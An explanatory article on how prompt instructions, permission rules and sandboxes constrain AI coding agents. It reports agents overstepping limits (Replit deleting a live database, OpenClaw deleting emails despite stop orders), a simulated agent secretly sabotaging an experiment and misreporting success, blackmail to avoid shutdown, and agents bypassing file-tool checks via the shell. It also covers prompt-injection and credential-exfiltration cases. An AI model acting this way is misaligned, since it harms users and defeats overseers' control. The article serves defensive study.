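# Permission flags, sandboxes and prompt instructions as safety controls on AI agents: what the agent can reach and which controls hold

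## How an agent acts, and where the three controls sit

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it has finished the task. Agents now write and test software, search the web, send email and reorganise files. The research on controls often covers three coding agents that run on a programmer's own computer: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

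Such a program starts out with a great deal of access. Unless something restrains it, it can read, change and delete whatever its user can, and it can send data wherever the user's network connection reaches. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared agents with operating systems, working through 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found no counterpart for 65 of them, and most of the missing ones were protections. (Ring 0 is the most privileged level at which a processor runs code.)

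Developers restrain agents in three main ways. A prompt-level instruction is a rule that the model receives as text. A permission rule is a setting that makes the program around the model allow, refuse or ask about a kind of action. A sandbox is an environment in which something other than the model, usually the operating system or a virtual machine, limits what the agent can do with files, processes and the network. For example, a user who wants the agent to leave everything outside the project folder alone can write a sentence in a project file, add a line to a settings file, or have the operating system block the process from opening other folders. These controls work at different moments and fail for different reasons, though they can look much alike to the user who sets them up.

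### The agent loop

A turn begins when the user types a request. The harness, the program around the model, then builds a prompt from it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of a Codex prompt: the model's standing instructions, definitions of the tools it may call, a description of the sandbox and when to ask for permission, any instructions from the user's own files, a note of the current folder, and finally the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that marks how much weight it should have.

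The model takes in this text and produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. It has no effect by itself. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and nothing on the user's machine changes until the harness acts.

A file-editing tool is typically a function inside the harness's own program. A shell tool, which runs commands, makes the harness start a separate process, and that process may start others, such as a test suite, a package installer or a script the agent wrote. Each process requests files and connections from the operating system, which grants or refuses them according to the process's limits and the account it runs under, by default the user's own.

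The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of these rounds. This puts web pages, error messages and the contents of strangers' files in the same prompt as the user's request and the developer's rules, all as text. Prompt injection exploits this mixing by getting the model to follow an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) divide the loop into eight finer stages. They surveyed 274 papers and found that most attacks target the stages where the model reasons and selects its next action, before the harness has received anything to check.

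### Where each control acts

A prompt-level instruction acts before the model chooses what to do. If it works, the model never makes the forbidden tool call. The enforcement point, meaning the component that stops a forbidden action, is the model itself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes defences of this kind as shaping what an agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it can do. A model that judges a request correctly may still act against that judgement. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a study of agents that receive forged claims, found that some models carried out the tool call after stating that the claim behind it was forged. In a fully logged re-run, 25 of 509 executions had both the statement and the tool call in a single response. Other models held back once they had detected the forgery.

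A permission rule acts later, when the harness receives the call. The harness compares the tool's name and arguments with its rules, then runs the call, refuses it, or asks a person. A permission mode sets the default for all calls, from asking every time to never asking. Ordinary code enforces these controls, so they do not depend on the model's cooperation, but the harness has little information to judge a call by. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, states that such rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. Guidance from the University of Vermont notes that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the shell, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

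A sandbox acts last, when the command runs. If a process tries to open a file or make a connection that the sandbox doesn't allow, the operating system or virtual machine blocks it. OpenAI's documentation says the Codex sandbox applies to the commands the agent starts as well as to built-in file operations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says all child processes inherit the same limits, so a command can't escape them by starting another script.

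A sandbox covers only what runs inside it, so an agent described as sandboxed may still take some actions outside the sandbox. According to Bolin, the sandbox described in Codex's prompt covers the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), must enforce their own limits.

OpenAI's Codex documentation treats permission rules and sandboxes as two layers. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval, for example before leaving the sandbox or using the network. An approval can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. This is an exception path, a built-in way for an action to bypass a control, and when it is used, safety depends on the judgment of whoever grants the approval.

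### The reference monitor and least privilege

The standard for judging such controls dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a user who deliberately tried to defeat them. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what its user is authorised to reach. The mechanism must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can certify a check that the program being checked can alter. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. Anderson contrasted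 this with operating systems of more than 100,000 instructions, whose size and complexity made validation virtually impossible.

Li and colleagues applied these conditions to the defences now in use. Rules in the system prompt met none of them, because the model may not follow the rules, injected text can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect. Hooks, small programs that intercept tool calls, could not be bypassed or tampered with but were only partly verifiable. A sandbox on the host machine met all three conditions, though its rating for verifiability is generous, because Li and colleagues counted a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson was worried about the size of the mechanism, and an ordinary sandbox relies on an operating-system kernel far larger than the ones Anderson thought too big to validate.

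In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Complete mediation requires every access to every object to be checked. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. That warning is directly relevant to present-day agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action from then on. Least privilege requires every program to run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified this mainly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error. In discussions of agents, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius.

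They also recommended that a system refuse by default and list what it permits, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone who forgets to permit a needed action finds out at once when the work stops, but may never notice in normal use that they forgot to forbid a dangerous one. An allowlist follows this advice by blocking everything that isn't on it, while a list of forbidden commands allows everything it leaves out.

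Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, formalize least privilege for agents. In their notation, auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses, and *A* is the authority that the user granted. An action overreaches when it uses any authority outside the grant, or auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*. An agent that tidies one folder with a tool that can alter the whole account can complete the task and still overreach. Li and Zhao cite tests in which frontier models, with no attacker present, kept to the least necessary authority from start to finish in under 15% of requests. One cause was that the broader tool often needed fewer arguments.

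From this, Li and Zhao argue that training and prompting cannot secure an agent's actions, since *A* is absent from the text the model receives. The claim is doubtful in that strong form, because Codex puts a description of its limits in the prompt, where the model can read part of *A*. A narrower claim holds, because a written grant in the prompt does not stop an action that exceeds it. Moving the check outside the model still leaves the grant to be specified, and an instruction such as "Tidy this project" does not list the files it covers. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a reference monitor for tool calls, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Li and Zhao also list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

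### Can the agent read it, change it or go around it?

These older ideas reduce to a practical test for any control on an agent.

An agent can often read the control that constrains it, and in Codex the harness gives it a description. This isn't necessarily a flaw. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a protection mechanism should not depend on its attackers' ignorance, and an agent that knows the boundary wastes less effort on actions that will be blocked. But if the control has a gap, the description can help an agent that is looking for a way past it.

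Assessing a control includes checking whether the agent can change it, either directly or by first changing who has permission to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to learn whether a user named O'Hara could access a file, one must check O'Hara's current permissions, whether O'Hara may change them, and whether O'Hara may change who may change them. Li and colleagues ran an equivalent check on the three coding agents. In the mode that skips permission prompts, each agent could write to its own settings file in five runs out of five, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a more restrictive mode. They did not test whether the harness then adopts the altered settings. An agent could also change its instructions, because text it wrote into a project's memory file became part of the model's input in the next session.

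Complete mediation requires a control to cover every route by which the agent can reach the same effect. The most concrete evidence against permission rules concerns this requirement. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips prompts. Li and colleagues gave the agent, running on gpt-6.1-sol, a task that required such a write. In all five runs the agent wrote the file through the shell, which the file tool's check did not cover, and in four of them the file tool had refused first. No attacker was involved, and the agent needed no unusual skill.

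### Four kinds of agent

How much any of these gaps matters depends on why the agent might cross the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The comparison of controls uses these reasons to distinguish four kinds of agent.

A mistaken agent underestimates what its action will affect because it has the facts wrong. For example, it may take a shared database for a test copy, or somebody else's code branch for its own.

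An overeager agent understands its task and has no other aim, but crosses a limit to finish it. Anthropic's incident log records an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other credentials it could use. In a post on automated approval, OpenAI attributes this behaviour to optimising agents for task completion, which pressures them to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

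A hijacked agent follows injected text. The underlying problem is much older than language models, and its name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost. Every check had worked correctly, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file.

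Li and colleagues class prompt injection as a confused deputy in this original sense, because the agent holds the user's authority and untrusted text induces it to use that authority. Hardy's preferred fix was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and authorises its use. The compiler could then have written the user's output only with a token the user had supplied. This fix is harder to apply to agents because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably separate them, whereas a programmer can write a compiler to keep its inputs apart.

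A deliberately misbehaving agent pursues an aim its operators would reject and treats the controls as obstacles to it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this behavior in practice, though it evaluated every model for it.

It may be impossible to tell from a single tool call which kind of agent made it. Anderson had the same difficulty with people and wrote simply of a "malicious user", partly to avoid futile arguments about motive. Anthropic likewise holds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. The kind of agent still affects how far to trust a control, because a rule that catches a mistaken agent every time can do very little against one that is searching for another route. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many unprotected systems of their day prevented mistakes well enough that any breach was probably deliberate, but insisted that this did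 not give those systems any security.

### One request, traced through all three controls

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project by deleting leftover files, sorting the folders and updating the notes. The project's instruction file forbids sending files off the machine. Partway through, the agent starts to send a private file of credentials to an outside server. Any of the four kinds of agent could do this. A mistaken agent takes the file for a harmless sample and uploads it as a backup. An overeager agent wants outside help with an error and shares the whole configuration, including the credentials. A hijacked agent follows an instruction planted in a file it was sorting. A deliberately misbehaving agent wants to keep the credentials somewhere it can use them later.

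At the prompt, the model has the user's request, the instruction and the contents of whatever it has opened so far, which is more context than any later check will have. It may well decline, but if it does not, no component checks its output against the instruction. Anthropic tested a similar case in February 2026. A researcher on an internal red team, which plays the attacker, persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 attempts. The test was harder for the model than the tidying example in one respect, because the request came from the user and not from a planted file, so nothing seemed out of place.

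The harness checks only the tool call. If the agent tries to open the private file with the built-in reading tool, a rule that denies access to that file stops it. But if the agent uses a shell command to run one of the project's own scripts, the harness can match its rules only against the text of the command, which may not mention the file or the server. A rule can instead ask a person to decide, but that person has been approving tidying steps all afternoon, and Anthropic found that users accept about 93% of permission prompts.

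The sandbox applies the same rules to opening a file and making a connection, whatever the purpose of the action. If the credentials are outside the folders the sandbox exposes, no tool or script inside it can open them. If they are inside the project, the agent can open them, because tidying requires access to the project. The outcome then depends on egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. If the sandbox has no network access, or its allowlist omits the server, the transfer fails for all four kinds of agent.

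An allowlist does not stop data from leaving through a server on the list. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The allowlist had to include that service for the product to run, and it checked only the destination, so it let the uploads through. Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission for everything that can be done through that address.

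The sandbox also can't stop the agent from deleting the wrong project files, because the user gave it write access to the folder for the job. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox from the start protects them better than checking what the agent sends out. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic leaves them in the host computer's own key store, where the agent can't open them and so can't send them anywhere.

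## Instructions in the prompt: rules the model may or may not follow

A written instruction is the easiest control to set up, since a developer or user only has to write a sentence. The model receives it as tokens, which are fragments of words, in the same sequence as the rest of its input. The markers that show each message's role are also tokens. An ordinary model's design doesn't force it to give more weight to the text after one marker than to the text after another, so the model has to learn in training to give a rule priority.

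### The instruction hierarchy

The usual name for this learned priority, the instruction hierarchy, dates from 2024. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often treated a developer's system prompt as no more important than text from users or strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs such as search results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction and carry on, or refuse if it can't proceed.

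The researchers used examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote instructions to inject into search results. The training improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data included none. The trained model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

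Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a model should ignore every instruction it meets while browsing or using a tool. A coding agent can't work like that, because it learns how to build the program and run the tests from the project's own documentation. It has to judge which instructions in a file belong to its job.

OpenAI now ranks system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why it is hard to train models to follow this ranking. A model may understand the ranking but fail a test because the instruction was too complicated. The models that grade the answers make mistakes, and a model can earn a high score by refusing nearly everything. OpenAI therefore wrote very simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as answering only "yes" or "no" when a lower-ranked message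 contains a conflicting instruction. After training on these tasks, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user messages, up from 0.83. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, and its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods assign privilege by a few role labels, which developers fix when they train the model. An agent may read a company policy, a colleague's project notes, its own memory file and a user's request during a task, and some of these must share a label. When two instructions with the same label conflict, the hierarchy doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

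*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the resulting boundary as brittle. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each conflict five times. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations. On average, the models upheld a system rule against a user's contrary request 84.6% of the time, but resisted instructions inside a tool result only 69.6% of the time. One configuration of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first kind of conflict and 61.2% on the second, so a model that usually upholds its developer's rules against a user's request may still follow instructions in a web page it retrieves.

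Those averages include weak models, and developers have released stronger ones since. Among the best performers, GPT-5.4 scored above 97% on both kinds of conflict, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in a tool result. But McCauley and colleagues generated their conflicts from templates, which is an easier test than an attacker who watches what fails and tries something else.

### What the agent can do to its own instructions

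An agent reads its instructions in full and can often write to the files that the harness uses to build later prompts. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, depends on this write access. Its agent writes important context into memory files that later sessions load automatically, according to codepointer's *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*.

This makes the agent useful over weeks, but it also lets an error or an attack outlast the session it began in. Anthropic warns that an injection that gets into a memory or project file is loaded again every time the agent starts, and that a growing share of context persists this way. Even without an attacker, an agent that copies a rule into its notes in looser words changes the rule for its next session, and the user may never look at the file.

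### Outweighed by the task

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software business leaders, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a halt to all changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

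In screenshots that SFist (2025) quotes, the agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action will give a plausible account whether or not it is true. But the agent could repeat the rule, which suggests that the rule was still in its context and that the agent put the work ahead of it. Lemkin had already complained that the agent constantly ignored code freezes.

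McCauley and colleagues found a similar weakness under controlled conditions. When the system prompt forbade one tool that the user's request called for, models obeyed 89.5% of the time. When it forbade all tools, which is closer to a code freeze, they obeyed only 53.2% of the time. A likely reason is that a model can still do the job in other ways when one tool is banned, but can do little except decline when all of them are.

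Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Replit responded by separating databases and making it safer to roll back changes. If an agent has no connection to the live database while it is developing an application, it can't delete that database, whether or not it follows its instructions. Models have improved as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors.

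### Lost from the context

A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session nears that limit, a harness may compact it, replacing older messages with a summary. A rule that someone typed into the conversation then reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

This appears to be how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails in February 2026. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before Yue connected it to the real one. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the original instruction in the process. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails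 Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the case as an agent ignoring a critical safety rule. If Yue is right about the cause, that description is slightly inaccurate, because the agent no longer had the rule when it deleted the emails.

Yue's weeks of testing were good evidence of how the agent handled a small inbox. But they couldn't reveal a failure that starts only when the text no longer fits in the context window, and a real deployment is likely to involve more text than a trial.

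The screenshots show Yue telling the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept deleting. Compaction doesn't explain this, because the messages were new. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model during the run, or the model received them and carried on. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer.

OpenClaw's developers have partly addressed the risk that compaction drops a user's rule. According to codepointer, the harness lets the agent save what matters to its memory files before compaction, but the agent decides whether that includes the rule. A user can instead write the rule into a file that the harness reloads, so that it survives compaction. If the agent can edit that file, however, it may still change the rule.

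### Overridden by injected text

Prompt injection creates a conflict of instructions on purpose, setting an attacker's text against an instruction that should rank higher.

The best-documented figures are for Anthropic's Claude models and come from benchmarks involving the security company Gray Swan. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the results for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported those for Opus 4.7, and TechFeed reported those for the two later models.

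| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

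The figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the later model was weaker. TechFeed says the newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had nearly saturated the older test. On the newer benchmark, Opus 5 cut the attack success rate after 15 attempts by more than half. Anthropic's September 2026 system card calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on that benchmark.

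A low failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, this gives about 10%, somewhat more than the 5 to 6% measured for Opus 4.7, so repetition alone is enough to explain the rise. Most pages an agent reads contain no attack, but an attacker who can publish many pages or send many emails gets many attempts.

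The rates also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker got past Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, which Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced to 2.09%, and that the model did much worse in a browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a large improvement. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers don't choose at random. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

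Training against injection can also backfire. Li and Zhao describe an open-weight model that rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark after special training. They then tested it with retrieved text containing a request to delete a user account, supposedly as part of a quality test. The untrained version refused, but the trained one deleted the account. It complied with 78% of attacks of this type because the text had none of the wording it had learned to associate with danger. The example supports Li and Zhao's inference that safety training can leave an agent less safe than before. But OpenAI's results carried over to attacks outside the training data, so training can evidently teach more than a list of suspicious phrases.

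The hierarchy is least useful when the attacker's text comes from the person the model is supposed to obey. In a small phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude sent credentials to an outside address at an employee's request in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action by whether it fits what the user wants. Because the employee had requested the transfer, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

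A system-level rule against sending credentials anywhere would have outranked the employee's message. But someone would have had to foresee the need for the rule, and the model would have had to recognise that it applied to one inconspicuous step in routine setup work. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic hold in this situation.

After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if any agent picked the prompt up. Later models have not closed this gap. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

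### Knowingly disobeyed

A model can also disobey an instruction that it understands and has in its context, even when no attacker is involved. In 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", models in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, in some cases to avoid being shut down. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt made these acts less common but did not eliminate them.

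In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models. In one simulation, the agent works at an AI company on an experiment that it believes will damage a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has heard its objection twice, told it that the decision is final, and restricted its right to post in the discussion. In the run the paper describes at length, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the lead asked pointed questions, and wrote that it had put its own assessment above her "explicit directives".

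In 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and hid it 11 times. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action, and it did so once. Open disobedience was much more common. In 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, each of these 11 models blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 13 times and Opus 4.7 twice.

These runs show that some current models can register a direct order from the person in charge and override it, at least in a simulation. The numbers can't serve as a ranking or as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario against a few of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail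 scenarios.

A model can also disobey an instruction for reasons that many people would support. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 found evidence that the owner of the laptop it was working on was misleading investors. The owner told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors anyway. The instruction to stop was the only control in place, and it failed because the model judged that something else mattered more. An operator who relies on an instruction is therefore relying on the model's judgement, whether or not that judgement is good.

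### What only an instruction can express

Instructions are worth writing despite this record because much of what people want from an agent can't be expressed any other way. Neither a permission rule nor a sandbox can express "fix the bug but don't change how the program behaves for existing customers" or "delete the drafts that are clearly out of date". Inside a folder that the agent needs to edit, whether a deletion is useful or disastrous depends only on how well the agent understands the task.

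Models follow some of these softer limits fairly well. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, average compliance with system rules was highest, at 93.8%, for rules about which topics the model could discuss and what stance it could take. Such limits would be very hard to write as permission rules. Anthropic likewise found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests.

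Stronger wording also helps. McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% with plain rules to 93.2% when the rules included an instruction to disregard attempts to override them. A detailed warning about injected instructions raised resistance to those in tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. Results varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9% with the detailed warning, while one Qwen 3 model stayed at about 5% however strong the warning was. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will protect another. A prompt also doesn't help if its content is wrong, as in the 2026 evaluations whose prompts said that agents had no internet access when they did.

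Many instructions, including Yue's, combine a matter of judgement with a limit that a program could check. Deciding which emails were worth keeping required a model that could read them, but the harness could have enforced the wait for approval by refusing every deletion until Yue confirmed it. Compaction would not have affected a rule enforced by the harness.

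## Permission modes and rules in the harness

A rule enforced by the harness works only if it identifies the dangerous action from the information in a tool call and nobody can change the rule unnoticed.

### One tool call in Claude Code

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and asks Claude Code to run one shell command that tests the project and then publishes the change to a shared server. The user has allowed the tests but denied publishing.

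Any hooks added by the user or an organisation run first. A hook can block a call, force a prompt, or skip one. According to Anthropic, the harness still checks the deny and ask rules after a hook approves a call, so the approval can't override them.

The harness then looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority. If one rule denies every command of a cloud-computing tool and another allows that tool's harmless listing command, the harness still blocks the listing command. This makes the outcome easier to predict, because an allow rule can't override a deny rule.

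Claude Code splits a combined command into its parts. The command runs without a prompt only if every part has permission, and one denied part blocks the whole command. For example, if a command runs tests and also includes a denied part, the tests don't run either.

If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. Manual mode asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode lets the agent change files in the working folder but asks about most other actions. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, sends most remaining actions to a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks them. "Don't ask" mode refuses every call that would otherwise need the user's approval.

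In bypass mode, Claude Code runs nearly everything immediately, and Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments. Deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply. Claude Code also asks before a deletion if it recognises that the target is a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, though users can turn off that prompt too.

A refusal often becomes part of the model's input. If the user rejects a call and adds a comment, the model receives the comment and continues working. In auto mode, the model is usually told which rule the classifier applied. This information can help a mistaken agent correct itself, but it can also help an agent set on the same result find another route. When a whole tool is denied, the harness instead removes it from the model's context, so the model never sees it as an option.

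### How Codex and Cursor arrange the check

Codex relies on its sandbox for most permission decisions. For a version-controlled folder, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends settings that let the agent read files, make edits and run commands inside the project without asking. The agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, so most approval requests concern extra access rather than particular commands. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes ready-made profiles for read-only work, work inside the project and full access. Users can add rules for particular commands, and administrators can add stricter ones. If these conflict, the most restrictive decision applies, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

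*Run Modes* describes three modes in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In Auto-review, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Allowlist mode has no classifier, and Run Everything has neither a classifier nor a sandbox. In May 2026 Cursor retired the option to ask the user about every call, but Allowlist mode with an empty list has the same effect.

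| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Rules, then a classifier for most other actions | A sandbox, with approval needed to go beyond it | An allowlist, then a sandbox, then a classifier |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until someone turns it on | On | On |
| Effect of switching off prompts | Deny and ask rules still apply; by default, commands can leave any sandbox | The sandbox stays on, unless the user picks the option that removes it too | No sandbox and no classifier |
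| Settings that overrule the user's | Managed settings | Managed requirements | Team settings |

The third row matters most to users tired of approval prompts. A Codex user can set approvals to "never" and keep the sandbox restrictions, so a command that needs more access fails. In Claude Code's bypass mode, a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt, unless someone has turned off such retries.

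In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) compared the three products for the security company NCC Group. All three had complex permission systems that interacted with their sandboxes, which made it harder to tell what an agent should be able to do. Plaskett also found that a vulnerability in one agent often turned up in another, because the developers had made similar design choices. The weaknesses below are therefore unlikely to be limited to the product used as the example.

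### The text of a command and its effect

A permission rule for shell commands is a pattern that the harness compares with the command's text, but any harm comes from what the command does. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to restrict a download program to one website. It calls such rules fragile because a model can write the same request in several ways, and the pattern matches only some of them.

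A rule that denies a program has the same weakness. It covers the way the model usually calls the program, and Anthropic states that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor likewise writes in its *permissions.json reference* that its allowlists are not a security boundary. Docker gives the same warning about its own agent's restricted mode and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

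The effect of a missed match depends on the kind of rule. If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, the user usually sees an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule fails to match a harmful one, the call goes on to the permission mode, and in bypass mode it runs. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode avoids this by refusing whatever the user hasn't approved in advance, apart from actions that never need approval, such as reading files in the working folder. This is close to the refusal by default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

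Even a precise allowlist can permit too much, because a command may do more than its name suggests. For example, a coding agent edits a project's tests as part of its work. If a user lets it run those tests without asking for approval, it can also run any code it puts in them. The harness matches the command's text against the rule, and that text stays the same and looks harmless whatever the tests contain.

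Many users grant much broader permission than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program the agent writes. It's unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, about half or more of the people with such rules had permitted practically anything. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier.

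### Several tools for one resource

Permission rules apply to tools, but a user usually wants to protect a file or control where data goes. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell file commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. Similarly, if a rule limits the built-in web-fetching tool to certain sites, the shell can still contact others. The agent in Li and colleagues' test of Gemini CLI used a workaround of this kind.

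An administrator's rule can have the same gap. OpenAI notes that on Windows, an administrator's ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's file tools but not to processes the shell starts.

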